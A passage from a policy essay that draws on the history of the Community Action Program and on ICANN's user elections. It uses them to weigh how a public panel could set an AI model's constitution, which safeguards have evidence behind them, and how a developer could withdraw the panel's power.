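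Four CAAs and the union of OEO's employees sued. In April, Judge William Jones ruled that the shutdown was "unauthorized by law, illegal and in excess of statutory authority". LaRochelle describes several separate faults:

- A budget proposal was only a request, so it could not give the president authority to close an agency that Congress had created.
- The administration had not sent Congress the reorganization plan that the law required for abolishing an agency.
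- Phillips had not given employees the required 30 days' notice.
- Nixon had never nominated Phillips for Senate confirmation, so Phillips was holding the post illegally. Four senators had brought a suit on this point.

Phillips resigned soon afterward. The agencies won because a statute protected OEO's existence and because they had the standing and money to go to court. The ruling did not depend on whether community action worked or whether poor people had a right to sit on boards. OEO was not popular in Washington, but over eight years its agencies had gained local partners, and its employees had jobs to defend.

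The judge could stop the closure but not the transfers. By the end of 1973, OEO kept only a handful of programs, including the Community Action Program. The Community Services Administration, a smaller agency that mainly delivered services, then replaced OEO.

### The closure of 1981

Ronald Reagan's administration learned from the lawsuit. It persuaded Congress to abolish the agency through the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of August 1981, and waited for the law to pass before starting the formal shutdown. The agency closed on September 30.

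Reagan gave the job to Dwight Ink, an experienced administrator who was not known as an ideologue. Ink consulted Democrats in Congress, including Senator Edward Kennedy, and worked with the union. He met the headquarters staff, answered employees' questions in a weekly newsletter and set up a service to help them find other jobs. The union sued anyway, but a judge found that the layoffs had followed the rules. Nearly a thousand people lost their jobs. In his report on the closure, Ink advised against putting combative people in charge of one, which LaRochelle reads as a reference to Phillips.

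Good management was only part of the difference. Reagan also had a Congress willing to repeal the law, and public-sector unions had lost support since 1973. Ink's politeness to employees left opponents with fewer grievances to organize around, but it could not have made the closure lawful.

Congress replaced the old program with the Community Services Block Grant, which the federal government divides among the states. States had to pass 90 percent of it to local bodies that kept the three-part board and other main features of community action. The agencies survived the loss of the federal office that had founded them, but they now depended on state governments, which OEO had often bypassed, and no national agency had community action as its main job.

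### The block grant in 2025 and 2026

Congress has kept funding the block grant over the objections of the current White House. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the president's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed eliminating it. Congress instead agreed on $775 million, $5 million more than the year before, according to NASCSP's *WAP Funding Heads to White House, CSBG, LIHEAP Receive Plus-Ups!* (2026). According to the news site VTDigger, the White House said the program had been "hijacked from true poverty reduction" for purposes such as equity and green energy, and again asked Congress to end it in 2027.

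The sum is small by historical standards. In 1980 the Community Services Administration had over $2 billion, nearly three-quarters of it for emergency help with energy bills. The remaining $500 million or so would be worth about $2 billion today, since prices have roughly quadrupled.

Even an appropriation did not guarantee payment. Schumer and Gillibrand (2026) complained in a letter to the White House budget director and the health secretary that, by April 2026, the administration had released money only for October 21 to January 30. They said New York alone was owed more than $27.7 million. In a separate letter, the Office of Senator Sanders (2026) called the delay of over $810 million illegal and unconstitutional. That amount is close to a full year's funding for the block grant and related programs, so the unpaid part was probably smaller.

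The Administration for Children and Families' *CSBG Quarters 2 and 3 Funding Release FY26* (2026) announced the missing payments on April 23, the date of the New York senators' letter. Members of Congress from both parties had been pressing for the money. North Dakota's three members of Congress are all Republicans. According to a statement in NASCSP's *CSBG Quarterly Member Call* (2026), about 35 staff in the state had been at risk of furlough, and more than 1,500 people had been at risk of losing services within weeks.

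The U.S. House of Representatives bill *To amend and reauthorize the Community Services Block Grant Act* (2025), which would renew the program's legal authority, had 31 sponsors by May 2026, eight of them Republicans. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November. A temporary law was funding the government at 2026 levels until December 11, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

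The community action agencies have outlasted the closure of their federal agency and a request to end their funding in 2026, but the request for 2027 was still pending in late November. A president cannot abolish them without Congress's agreement, and they have supporters in nearly every congressional district. But the administration delayed their funding for a few months without winning a vote in Congress, and a delay that long can do much of the damage that abolition would to an agency with little cash.

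### What a developer could do alone

Nearly every retreat from community action required an act of Congress or a decision by an elected local government. An AI developer that gave a public panel power over its model's values could reduce or withdraw that power through an internal decision, unless a law or contract prevented it.

| Step in the program's history | Who had to act | What a developer could do |
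|---|---|---|
| Reserve money for national programs | Congress | Remove subjects from the panel's control |
| Fix the division of seats | Congress | Change who sits on the panel |
| Designate another agency | A state or local government, under the 1967 law | Recognize a different panel |
| Delay payments | The administration | Postpone training on the panel's decisions |
| Close the program | Congress; a court stopped Nixon from acting alone | Train the next model without the panel's rules |

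A developer might let a panel of tenants set the rules for a housing chatbot, then announce that its lawyers will handle questions about rent strikes because they raise legal risks. The panel would still control tone, privacy and how the chatbot explains repairs. Later, the developer could take over privacy too. As with Head Start, there might be a good reason for removing each subject from the panel's control, and the panel could be busy every month while deciding less and less.

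Postponing a rule might leave no record, while removing subjects from the panel's control would leave one if the developer published the list. Developers replace their models often, so a developer could accept the panel's rule about rent, promise to include it in the next round of training, and then release two new models without it. Tenants would have to test each model to find out, whereas a community action agency knew at once when its check did not arrive.

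A developer could most easily end the panel's power when training a new model. Closing OEO meant dismissing employees and stopping grants that agencies were counting on, and both groups could sue over what they had lost. But a new model has no public rules until the developer adds them. The developer could leave the old model untouched, keep the panel's constitution on its website and use a different text for the successor.

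Communities that run their own copies of an open-weight model are better protected, because the developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. But if the developer stopped publishing new weights, these communities' models would slowly fall behind.

### ICANN's elections

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has already given internet users binding power and taken it back in this way. ICANN, a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the system of domain names, such as those ending in .com. Its original bylaws provided for 19 directors: nine to represent internet users at large, nine from technical and business bodies, and the president. Users were to choose people to govern ICANN, rather than vote on its policies as Facebook's users later did.

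In 2000 the board opened five of the nine user seats to election, one for each region of the world, and let directors from the founding board keep the other four. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email and postal address could register. ICANN mailed each applicant a code, which they had to enter online to become a voting member. About 158,000 people registered, some 76,000 completed the process, and 34,035 voted that October.

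| Region | Votes cast | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, of the Japanese company Fujitsu |
| Europe | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association |
| North America | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, an American engineer |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, a Brazilian computer scientist |
| Africa | 130 | Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian computer scientist |

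Turnout was about 45 percent of the members who had completed registration, far higher than in Philadelphia or Cleveland, but only about one in ten thousand of the several hundred million people then online voted. Because seats were divided by region, a voter in Africa also had about 136 times as much influence over a seat as a voter in Asia.

Much of the campaign was a contest to register supporters before the voting. Japanese companies and industry groups urged employees to sign up, and neighboring countries organized their own drives. In Germany, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* promoted registration. Researchers and advocates who reviewed the election in the NGO and Academic ICANN Study were troubled by this national competition. Most of it was ordinary mobilization rather than fraud, but it favored countries with large companies or interested newspapers.

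The results were also awkward for ICANN. A committee it had appointed nominated most of the candidates, but members could add others by petition. Auerbach and Müller-Maguhn, both critics of ICANN, reached the ballot that way.

ICANN then asked a committee led by Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, what to do about the user seats. Both the committee and the researchers' group proposed keeping the elections but changing how they worked. In late 2001 the committee recommended that domain name holders elect six directors, about a third of the board. The researchers' group wanted an open electorate and a larger share of seats.

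Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, rejected that course in February 2002 in *ICANN – The Case for Reform*. He argued that a self-selected electorate of unknown people was open to capture, and that ICANN had a technical job to do and should not be an experiment in global democracy. He also thought ICANN could not succeed without more support from governments. The following month the board declined to schedule new elections.

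Lynn's worry about capture was reasonable. A company that could register a few thousand employees could have decided the North American seat, and a few dozen organized voters might have decided Africa's. But Bildt's committee had proposed a remedy, which was to limit the vote to domain name owners, whom registries already had on record. Excluding users without a domain name would have been a serious fault, but the board's decision excluded all users. The election's flaws justified changing it but do not explain why the board ended voting altogether. Two of the board's critics had won seats, so it is hard to accept the stated reasons as complete.

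ICANN's new bylaws in December 2002 replaced the elections with a nominating committee, which chose eight of the 15 voting directors. Users received an advisory committee, which could send delegates to the nominating committee and a liaison to the board who could speak but not vote. On Arnstein's ladder, users fell from a share in control to placation. In 2010 they regained one voting seat, which organizations of users fill on their behalf, but ICANN has never restored the open election.

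The board could make the change without outside approval because ICANN's bylaws stated that its voting "members" were not members in the legal sense. Under California law, legal members of a nonprofit can vote on changes that harm their voting rights. Auerbach won a lawsuit in 2002 for access to ICANN's records because the law gave every director that right, but his voters had no comparable right to keep his seat.

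The number of elected seats mattered too. ICANN had promised nine but filled only five in the first election. Amending the bylaws required a two-thirds vote, or 13 of the 19 directors, so the other 14 directors could have cancelled the second election even if all five elected directors had voted against it. Nine elected directors voting together could have blocked the change, because only ten others would have remained.

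## What the program achieved

Community action lasted long enough for researchers to study its effects, unlike ICANN's board elections, which the board ended after a single vote. Researchers asked whether participation changed the schools, charities and employers that poor people dealt with, whether it built political skill, and whether it reduced poverty. These questions need separate answers, because a program could train a future mayor without improving schools, or improve schools without raising parents' incomes.

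### Why OEO had so little data

OEO made its first grants without a plan to measure their effects. Robert Levine, who later headed its research and evaluation office, told the LBJ Presidential Library (1969) that the staff had expected routine records to supply the figures they needed, but "the damned numbers never materialized!" OEO did not set up a separate evaluation division until about 1967, too late to record what local schools and welfare agencies had been like before the program began.

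Levine thought most of the services that CAAs provided were good but most of their administration was poor. He cared more about whether CAAs had changed the institutions around the poor, which OEO had judged mainly by anecdote. He still called CAP very successful in this respect, though he guessed that few people agreed. Arnstein disagreed, writing in 1969 that participation in most of the 1,000 local programs let officials claim they had considered everyone's views while only some people benefited. Neither opinion is strong evidence, because Levine had helped run OEO and Arnstein gave no count of the programs she had in mind.

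Early conflicts also had a lasting effect on the program's reputation. Levine complained that Moynihan, its best-known critic, took his examples from 1965 or from before the program existed, and made little use of later events. By Levine's account, most agencies had ended up between Chicago's, which the mayor controlled, and the Syracuse project, which had no support in city hall. He considered both extremes ineffective. His predecessor, Joseph Kershaw, had made a similar argument to Congress in 1967, in a written reply to a study by Kenneth Clark, HARYOU's founder. As the library's interviewer remembered it, Kershaw held that agencies worked where their boards brought officials, residents and private groups together. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any agency that did well could be called balanced afterward.

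### A comparison of fifty cities

OEO eventually paid the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago for a more systematic study. *Community Organization Efforts, Political and Institutional Change and the Diffusion of Change* (Vanecko, Orden and Hollander 1970) compared a random sample of 50 cities with at least 50,000 people. Between November 1968 and January 1969, interviewers tried to question 23 people in every city and reached 95 percent of them. In each city, eleven of the 23 worked for the CAA or sat on its board. The other twelve were three parent-teacher association (PTA) presidents, three directors of private social service agencies, three personnel officers at large employers and three neighborhood political leaders.

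The twelve outsiders described their institutions in 1964 and in 1968, and the researchers calculated the change. To keep the outsiders from giving the CAA too much credit, separate interviewers asked them what had changed and only then mentioned the agency. The researchers then sorted the 50 agencies by the goals their directors and board members said they emphasized. Seventeen agencies concentrated on education and social services, 15 on employment and 18 on organizing poor neighborhoods.

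The three groups of cities were compared on 38 measures of change, such as whether a charity served more poor people or a school cooperated with outside programs. If an agency's goals made no difference, each group should have come first on about 13 measures. Cities with organizing agencies came first on 21, those with employment agencies on 12 and those with service agencies on three, with two ties.

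| Institutions | Measures of change | Measures on which cities with organizing agencies came first |
|---|---|---|
| Private social service agencies | 12 | 9 |
| Public schools | 13 | 8 |
| Employers | 8 | 1 |
| Neighborhood political organizations | 5 | 3 |

Some of the differences were large. The share of services going to the poor rose sharply in 72 percent of the cities with organizing agencies, compared with 43 and 35 percent in the other two groups. Employers changed most where the agency concentrated on jobs. Organizing agencies did badly on the hiring of minority staff in schools, which many residents would have cared about. Only 14 percent of their cities scored high on this measure, compared with 60 percent of cities with employment agencies. Vanecko and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

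Ten of the 38 results passed a lenient test of statistical significance, and about four would have passed by chance alone. Eight of the ten favored organizing. The pattern is real but weaker than it looks, because the researchers derived six of the social service measures from the other six. They had also started with thirteen hypotheses and settled on this one after seeing the data. They rightly planned to test it on a second sample of 50 cities.

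Another weakness is the reliance on memory. A PTA president had to recall how a school had treated parents four years earlier, and in a city with many meetings and petitions she might have remembered more change than there was.

The hardest problem is that nobody assigned agencies to cities at random. An agency may have taken up organizing because its city was already changing. The researchers used a statistic called gamma, which compares every pair of cities that differ on two traits:

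gamma = (pairs that differ in the same direction − pairs that differ in opposite directions) ÷ all such pairs

Gamma, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.73 between a neighborhood's general level of political activity and visible organizing by its antipoverty centers. This means that in more than 86 percent of the pairs of cities that differed on both measures, the city with the more active neighborhood also had the centers that organized more. The centers may have increased political activity, or they may have joined residents who were already active.

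To check, the researchers divided the cities into groups by size, region, poverty, race, political activity and CAP spending, and looked for the same link within each group. Across 228 such comparisons, the link between organizing and change became noticeably weaker in 35 and noticeably stronger in 38, so none of the six traits accounts for it. But they tested one trait at a time, and splitting 50 cities into "high" and "low" leaves large differences within each half. The cities could also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. *Community Power and Community Mobilization* scored 31 American communities and found that those where more people shared power participated more in four federal programs, including the War on Poverty. Such places might have had more responsive schools and charities without any federal help.

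Organizing probably pushed some local institutions to change, especially charities, which shared the agencies' aims and had few resources to resist them. An agency's commitment to letting the poor share in its own decisions was less consistently linked to change than its work organizing residents outside. This suggests that residents got more from groups that could approach a school or a charity directly than from seats on the agency's board. It does not show that board seats were useless, since the researchers measured commitment to participation, not how many votes the poor members won.

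Vanecko and colleagues described the ideal agency as one whose centers helped residents organize but stayed out of militant activity and did not press demands of their own. That advice rests on very few cases. Only 20 agencies scored high on organizing, and the researchers divided them into four types, an average of five per type.

### Political skill and votes

Eisinger's survey of Black officials remains the best evidence that the program developed leaders, though many of them might have run for office anyway. The 50-city study found that neighborhoods in cities with organizing agencies more often became better organized and made more demands on public bodies, the strongest of its 38 results. In some cities the share of residents who belonged to community organizations rose by 10 percentage points or more, so the growth was not limited to a few leaders.

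These residents did not vote more often. Participation in elections rose least often in the cities with organizing agencies. Vanecko and colleagues suggested that people might first join groups and demonstrate, then register, and vote only later. Four years of data were not enough to test that idea. Alternatively, people who could petition a school board directly may have seen less point in voting.

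Bailey and Duquette looked for an effect on votes over a longer period, in congressional elections from 1950 to 1972. After 1964, turnout rose in counties with larger nonwhite populations. By 1968, it had risen about two percentage points more in counties whose nonwhite share was ten points higher. Almost all of this happened in the South, where the Voting Rights Act of 1965 was removing barriers to Black registration, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from community action. Bailey and Duquette also compared counties by poverty and race rather than by grant size, which makes the program's effect even harder to isolate.

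Democrats did not benefit much from these voters. The party's share of the vote in 1968 fell in counties with larger nonwhite populations, again because of the South, and Bailey and Duquette think a white backlash may be the reason. A county's turnout can rise because newly organized residents vote or because their opponents do, and county totals do not show which group voted.

### Where the money went

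Bailey and Duquette matched federal grant records to county data to find out whether the program's money reached the poor. They compared counties in the same state because OEO was free to choose which of them to fund.

CAP gave more money to poorer counties. From 1965 to 1968, grants totaled about $8 more per resident where the poverty rate was 16 percentage points higher, and about $14 more where the nonwhite share was higher by the same amount. Counties that had supported Johnson in 1964 also did somewhat better, but politics explained no more than 1 percent of the variation between counties, compared with about 25 percent for the New Deal programs of the 1930s. Members of powerful congressional committees got nothing extra for their districts. This is good evidence that Washington did not distribute the grants mainly to reward political friends, although there was patronage at the local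 level in Philadelphia.

The pattern was much weaker in the South, where poverty and race explained less than 1 percent of the variation in funding, compared with about a quarter elsewhere. Some of the poorest counties in the country, in eastern Mississippi, rural Georgia and the eastern Carolinas, received no grants. In the program's first fiscal year, Mississippi got about 3 percent of the money the Act's formula allotted to it. OEO could bypass a hostile state government only if somebody in the county was able and willing to run a program. Finding such a person may have been least likely where officials had the most control over poor people's jobs and votes.

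CAP grants could be large by local standards, even though the program's national budget was small. In 791 counties, average yearly grants were more than double what local governments had spent on public welfare in 1962, and in another 83 funded counties, local governments had spent nothing on it that year. Agencies in these counties had a real chance to make a difference.

### Poverty itself

Poverty fell quickly while the program was growing, but community action cannot have directly caused much of the decline. The official rate dropped from 19 percent in 1964 to about 11 percent in 1973, and Levine put the decline during his years at OEO at roughly eight million people. Vanecko and colleagues calculated that CAP spent about $40 a year for each poor person. For a family of four that is $160, about 5 percent of the $3,300 that Levine gave as the poverty line. Most of that money paid for services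 that did not count as income. CAAs also employed 85,000 poor people in 1967. Even if each of those jobs had lifted a family of four out of poverty, the total would have been 340,000 people, about 4 percent of Levine's eight million.

Most of the rest came from economic growth and from much larger programs. The poverty researcher Sheldon Danziger told Cohen (2015), in *Looking Back at the War on Poverty*, that wages were rising for workers at every level of education when the War on Poverty began. Higher Social Security benefits and the new health programs, Medicare and Medicaid, then greatly reduced poverty among the elderly. After the early 1970s, growth mostly benefited people who were already well off, and the official poverty rate stopped falling. The official measure also ignores food stamps and tax credits. The fall in poverty during the 1960s therefore proves little about community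 action, and neither does President Reagan's joke that the government had fought poverty "and poverty won."

OEO invited that kind of judgment when Shriver said in 1966 that the country could end poverty within ten years. Levine told the LBJ Presidential Library that the forecast came from an internal plan covering all federal antipoverty programs, many of which OEO didn't control. The cost of the Vietnam War had already forced sharp and unexpected cuts to the budgets the planners were counting on. OEO was still judged by a promise about the whole government's work, and CAP was only about half of OEO.

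Institutions could also change without any participation by the poor. According to Danziger, the Johnson administration refused to make Medicare payments to segregated hospitals, and hospitals across the South desegregated. More Black women then gave birth in hospitals, and Black infant mortality fell. The federal government achieved this by attaching a condition to a large sum of money. Schools faced a similar condition on federal aid, so some of the changes reported in the 50-city study may have come from federal rules rather than local pressure.

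For a similar reason, the success of individual services is weak evidence about whether participation helped. Danziger told Cohen that Head Start improved poor children's education in the long run, and Bailey and Duquette cite studies that found lasting gains in health from other War on Poverty programs. These results show that preschool and medical care can help poor families. They don't show whether participation helped, because that would require comparing centers where parents made the main decisions with similar centers where staff did. The same is true of legal services, since a good lawyer can stop an eviction whether or not tenants sit on the board that hired her.

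### What agencies say their purpose is now

Community action agencies still work in almost every county, but few describe their purpose as giving poor people power. Kane (2025), in *From Democratic Engagement to Individual Self Sufficiency*, analyzed the mission statements of agencies across the country and found that most treat poverty as a problem of individuals whom experts should help. A minority still describe it as a shared problem that communities should work on together.

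A mission statement is a weak guide to what an agency does. Directors may choose words to please state officials or donors, and federal law still requires board seats for representatives of the poor regardless. The study also doesn't show when the language changed. Many agencies already concentrated on services in the 1960s, including about a third of those in Vanecko's sample, so some that appear to have retreated may have focused on services from the start. Even so, a poor resident who reads that her local agency exists to make people self-sufficient has little reason to suspect that the law reserves a third of its board seats for representatives of the poor.

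### How to judge a community-set constitution

A developer that let a community write its AI constitution could avoid OEO's first mistake by measuring before it changed anything. If a panel of tenants were to set a housing chatbot's rules on rent and eviction, for example, an independent group could first collect 500 questions from tenants, keep them secret from the developer, and record the existing model's answers. The developer would then train a new version on the tenants' rules, and judges would score both versions' answers against each rule without knowing which version they were reading.

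Such a test can identify cause much better than the 50-city study could. Researchers could not observe Chicago both with and without an organizing agency, but a developer can train two copies of one model on different texts, as Anthropic did with its public and standard constitutions. A third copy, trained on rules that housing lawyers wrote without tenants, would be especially useful. If it gave the same answers as the copy trained on the tenants' rules, the tenants' participation would have made no difference to the model's behavior, however fair the process was.

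Participation might still have made the rules more acceptable to the people who live with them. To find out, researchers would have to survey a random sample of affected tenants, most of whom would have had no part in the process. Turnout or applause from the panel would not be enough evidence. The survey could describe the rules to everyone but explain how the panel made them to only half, chosen at random. Any difference between the halves would then come from the process, not the content of the rules. The most informative answers would come from tenants who dislike a rule, because a process has authority only if some of the people who lost are willing to accept the result.

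Effects on people outside the process are the hardest to measure. Better advice about withholding rent might prevent evictions, or it might lead small landlords to screen applicants more strictly, which would hurt people who have never used the chatbot. The developer could offer the new version first in buildings chosen at random, and researchers could follow evictions and new leases in all of them. They would need a large trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

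n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. To detect a fall in the yearly eviction rate from 5 percent of tenants to 4 percent, they would need 16 × 0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 0.01², or about 6,900 tenants in each group. In practice they would need more, because tenants in one building tend to have the same landlord and similar problems. A single tenants' panel could not run such a trial, but several cities could combine their results.

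When a hard rule is meant for every user of a shared model, researchers could compare users with and without the rule only while the developer delayed it for some of them. Once everyone has it, they can compare only before and after, and they would face the same difficulty as those who tried to separate the effects of community action from those of the Voting Rights Act. The panel and the developer would also have to agree in advance on what counts as success. A panel that controls a chatbot's answers can reasonably promise tenants accurate advice about repairs, but promising to end evictions would repeat Shriver's mistake.

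## Safeguards and the evidence for each

In December 1968, a year after the Green Amendment, OEO replaced its earlier guidance on participation with a long list of minimum rules. The rules covered details as small as babysitting money, and many addressed problems local boards had already run into. Most would need little change to fit an AI constitution, but it is harder to establish which ones worked.

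The list appears in *Participation of the Poor in the Planning, Conduct and Evaluation* (1968), an Office of Economic Opportunity instruction that went to community action agencies with CAP Announcement 68-14. Some of its rules carried out *Public Law 90-222* (1967), which contained the Green Amendment. Others survive in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, whose section on three-part boards dates from 1998. The instruction ended with a short summary of poor people's rights, and a 1976 handbook from the U.S. Government Printing Office still had an appendix with the same title.

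A written rule does not show that anyone followed it. The instruction also came too late for the 50-city study of community action, whose interviews ended a month later. The table therefore grades each safeguard by what happened where people used it. Evidence is direct if the safeguard was in use and visibly worked. It is suggestive if the result fits but something else could explain it, or if the evidence comes from another field. It is absent if the case for the safeguard rests only on reasoning from past failures.

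| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope of authority | Disputes over who decides | Suggestive |
| Guaranteed seats | Exclusion, and decisions that officials will not carry out | Direct for who sits on a board; suggestive for stability |
| Selection that does not depend on turnout | Control by a small organized group | Absent |
| Right to petition for seats | Groups left off the board | Absent |
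| Limits on terms and conflicts of interest | Patronage | Absent |
| Paid time and independent technical help | Dependence on the staff of the stronger side | Suggestive |
| Funding and legal standing that the grantor cannot end alone | Withdrawal of power | Direct |
| Written reasons and appeal | Overruling without explanation | Suggestive |
| A record of losing views | False consensus | Absent |

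### A written scope of authority

The 1964 Act did not specify what the poor could decide, and in Chester rival groups fought over this undefined role. In 1967 the U.S. Congress listed the powers of a CAA's governing board. The board could appoint senior staff, set major personnel, fiscal and program policies, approve overall plans and priorities, and approve applications for federal money. But where a local government ran the agency, the law gave the board only "a full opportunity to participate" in developing programs, which again left its power partly undefined.

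The law also forbade OEO's director to set "binding national priorities" for general community action money. Its next section listed eight national programs with their own purposes, from Head Start to family planning, and reserved at least $25 million for emergency food and medical aid in fiscal year 1968. A board had real freedom over the general fund, but it could not stop Congress from putting more of the budget elsewhere.

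Open conflict declined after Congress wrote the list, but mayors had also gained more control by then, so the evidence for a written scope is only suggestive. A recent case without a written scope also supports having one. *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 policy brief by the legal scholar Gilman, describes a federal law that told states to seek "stakeholder input" before they made home care workers use a tracking app. The law did not define the phrase, and states left labor and disability advocates out of the decision. One caretaker, Nancy Morrell, could not get into the system for several weeks, and her paychecks came late.

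An AI constitution could list the subjects a panel decides, the subjects the developer keeps, and who settles doubtful cases. For a housing chatbot, a panel of tenants might decide how it answers questions about rent, repairs and eviction, while the developer keeps control of security. The developer should need the panel's consent to move a subject from the tenants' list to its own. But any list gets out of date. If the chatbot is later able to file court papers, neither list will cover that, so the constitution also needs a default for new subjects.

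### Seats for the people affected and for officials

OEO withheld money from Philadelphia until the city put more poor people on its board, which is direct evidence that a rule about board membership can change who serves when funding depends on compliance. It is much less certain that the seats gave poor people influence.

The Office of Economic Opportunity tried to stop the majority from bypassing representatives of the poor. Executive and policy committees had to include them in roughly the same proportion as the full board. At least half the members had to be present for a vote, and nobody could vote by proxy. On a board of 30 with ten representatives of the poor, 15 members made a quorum. If all ten attended with only five others, the ten could win any vote. If proxies had been allowed, the 15 absent members could have outvoted them.

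The instruction also set different shares for different bodies:

| Body | Share for representatives of the poor |
|---|---|
| Governing board of a CAA | At least one-third |
| Advisory committee for one program, such as Head Start | At least half |
| Board of a delegate agency covering only part of a city or county | More than half |
| Neighborhood organization | Up to all the seats |

Poor residents generally made up a larger share of the members on bodies with less power. When a neighborhood organization received major responsibility for policy or funding, OEO required it to include elected officials too.

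Those officials could get schools and welfare offices to carry out a plan, and they had some reason to defend an agency they helped run. The organizing project in Syracuse had no such defenders and closed within the year. Three-part boards have lasted since 1967, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that more than 1,000 of the agencies they govern served 15.6 million people in fiscal year 2015.

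But seats for officials also reduced the poor's share of power. After the Green Amendment, the poor held slightly fewer seats on the average board. This tradeoff is hard to avoid, because the people who can carry out a decision are often the people whose power it limits. The evidence that these seats made agencies more stable is also weaker than it looks, because agencies that got along with city hall might have survived with any kind of board.

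The current U.S. Code keeps the same three-part division for private agencies. A public agency may instead use "another mechanism" if the state specifies one that ensures low-income people take part in decisions. That exception could allow either a good local design or a weak committee.

The developer's engineers must carry out decisions about an AI model, and they may know that a rule about legal advice would make the model refuse harmless questions. A panel without them could pass rules that fail in training, but the affected public needs guaranteed seats even more. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* points out that some AI projects give priority to users or the general public over the wider set of people a system affects.

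A double majority would let engineers take part without letting them outvote tenants. A rule would pass only if most of the panel and most of its tenants supported it. On a panel of 30 with ten tenants, the other 20 members could pass anything by simple majority, but under a double majority they would need six tenants. Tenants would still need allies to pass their own rules, so a panel meant to give them the power to set values should also give them at least half the seats. More vetoes would mean more deadlocks, and the constitution would have to specify which rule applied during a deadlock. Neither the 1967 law nor OEO's instruction called for a double majority, so the 1960s provide no evidence of how well it works.

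### Selection that does not depend on turnout

Low turnout made it easy for small organized groups to win board elections. The 1967 law required "democratic selection procedures" to make board members representative of the poor, and the present law uses nearly the same words. Neither law sets a minimum turnout or requires an election. The best-studied cities used appointments, nominations and elections rather than lotteries, so the record does not show whether random selection would have prevented capture.

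A lottery also has a drawback, because the tenants it selects have no voters to report to. Under OEO's instruction, representatives had to report back to their neighborhoods, discuss the issues on the next agenda and get residents' "directions and contributions". An AI constitution could create a similar duty by requiring an open session with other tenants before each binding vote.

The panel would need more notice than a CAA board did. OEO required agencies to send members the agenda five days ahead. That may be enough time to read a budget, but it is hardly enough to test how a model answers several hundred questions. The organizer would also need a list of tenants to draw names from. A landlord who supplied that list could leave people off it, so a public address register would be safer.

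### The right to petition for seats

Because any fixed division of seats will leave somebody out, the U.S. Congress required CAAs to let community agencies and groups of the poor petition for better representation. OEO's instruction had each CAA set the required number of signatures in its bylaws, between 50 and 100, and gave petitioners a public hearing.

Fifty signatures were 5 percent of the poor residents in a rural county that had 1,000 of them, but only 0.05 percent in a city that had 100,000. The fixed number kept the right usable in large places, whereas the number of votes Facebook required for a binding result rose with its membership until it was impossible to reach.

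A petition entitled a group to a hearing but did not guarantee it a seat. The board that had left the group out also decided whether to admit it. Boards were limited to 51 seats, so a full board could add a member only by removing one. Under this procedure, in a case like Chester's, a rival group would have taken its complaint to a public meeting instead of making it by telephone. The procedure might also have encouraged factions to split to claim more seats. The record has no count of petitions or of the seats groups gained through them, so there is no evidence that the right to petition worked. But *Title 42* of the U.S. Code still requires states to assure a way to petition for groups that consider themselves underrepresented.

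People who had left work to care for relatives could petition for a seat on an AI panel that sets rules on hiring. An outside body should hear the petition, because the existing members would have to share their power with anyone they admitted. That body would also have to check that the signatures came from real people, since online signatures are easy to fake. If it accepted the petition, it could reserve a seat for caregivers and fill it by lot, so that the petition's organizers would not automatically get the seat.

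### Limits on terms and conflicts of interest

The 1967 law limited board members to three consecutive years and six in total. It also required agencies to keep their work free of "any taint of partisan political bias or personal or family favoritism". They had to adopt impartial rules for promotion, guard against financial conflicts of interest and give the public reasonable access to their books. These rules targeted patronage like Philadelphia's and gaps in records like those investigators had found in Harlem. The law also restricted the use of agency positions for political purposes, which would have been a narrower response to the Syracuse campaign than closing the whole project.

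The term limit prevented neighborhood leaders from holding seats indefinitely, but it did not apply to public officials, which gave them an advantage in experience. If a board replaced a third of its term-limited members every year, so that each served three years, those members would at any moment have served an average of about a year and a half, while a mayor's representative might have served ten years. The Black officials in Eisinger's survey who had been active in community action had spent an average of 3.9 years in it, longer than the law let a poor member stay on a board without a break.

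The law's current section on boards contains no term limit. Nobody has shown that capture became more or less common after Congress dropped the limit. The reasoning for conflict-of-interest rules is stronger, because a member whose cousin depends on the agency for a job has an obvious reason to stay quiet.

Members of an AI panel should disclose payments from the developer, its competitors and companies with a stake in a rule. They could also agree not to work for the developer for two years after leaving. That restriction would make it harder to recruit experts, who may expect to work for AI companies later. The same terms of office should apply to tenants and the developer's representatives, and they should be staggered so that some experienced members always remain.

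### Paid time and independent technical help

King Ferry's farmworkers could not have used a seat on a board that met while they were picking beans. The Office of Economic Opportunity required agencies to hold meetings at times convenient for representatives of the poor. It also told agencies to pay for the representatives' transport and babysitting, give them an allowance, and provide translated papers and an interpreter for members who did not speak English.

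Poor members also needed independent advice. The instruction allowed agencies to fund neighborhood organizations to hire their own lawyers, planners and trainers. The stated aim was for residents to take part "on a basis of equality with those who are not poor". But agencies did not have to fund these experts, and could refuse to pay for advice they expected to be critical.

According to the Center for Progressive Reform, reformers proposed a "People's Counsel" to represent the poor whenever a federal rule would substantially affect them. The idea lost momentum amid the cost of the Vietnam War and a political backlash. Such an office could have built expertise that no neighborhood group could afford, though poor people would have had to trust lawyers they had not chosen.

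Evidence from environmental programs supports giving communities independent help. Gilman cites research finding that technical advisers for affected communities increased public confidence in projects and improved decisions. After eighteen months of paid work, Harlem's groups also produced a plan that impressed federal officials. Neither result isolates the advisers' effect, because communities that get advisers may also have more responsive officials.

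An AI panel would need advisers with enough access to the model to run their own tests. Suppose 24 tenants each work six hours a month for $30 an hour. Paying them would cost about $52,000 a year, while hiring two engineers to advise them at $200,000 each would cost $400,000. A developer that paid the tenants but provided only its own engineers would avoid most of the expense while keeping most of the influence. Pay can also become patronage if someone can give or withhold it at will, so a fixed allowance for everyone who attends is less risky than a job that an official hands out.

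### Funding and legal standing

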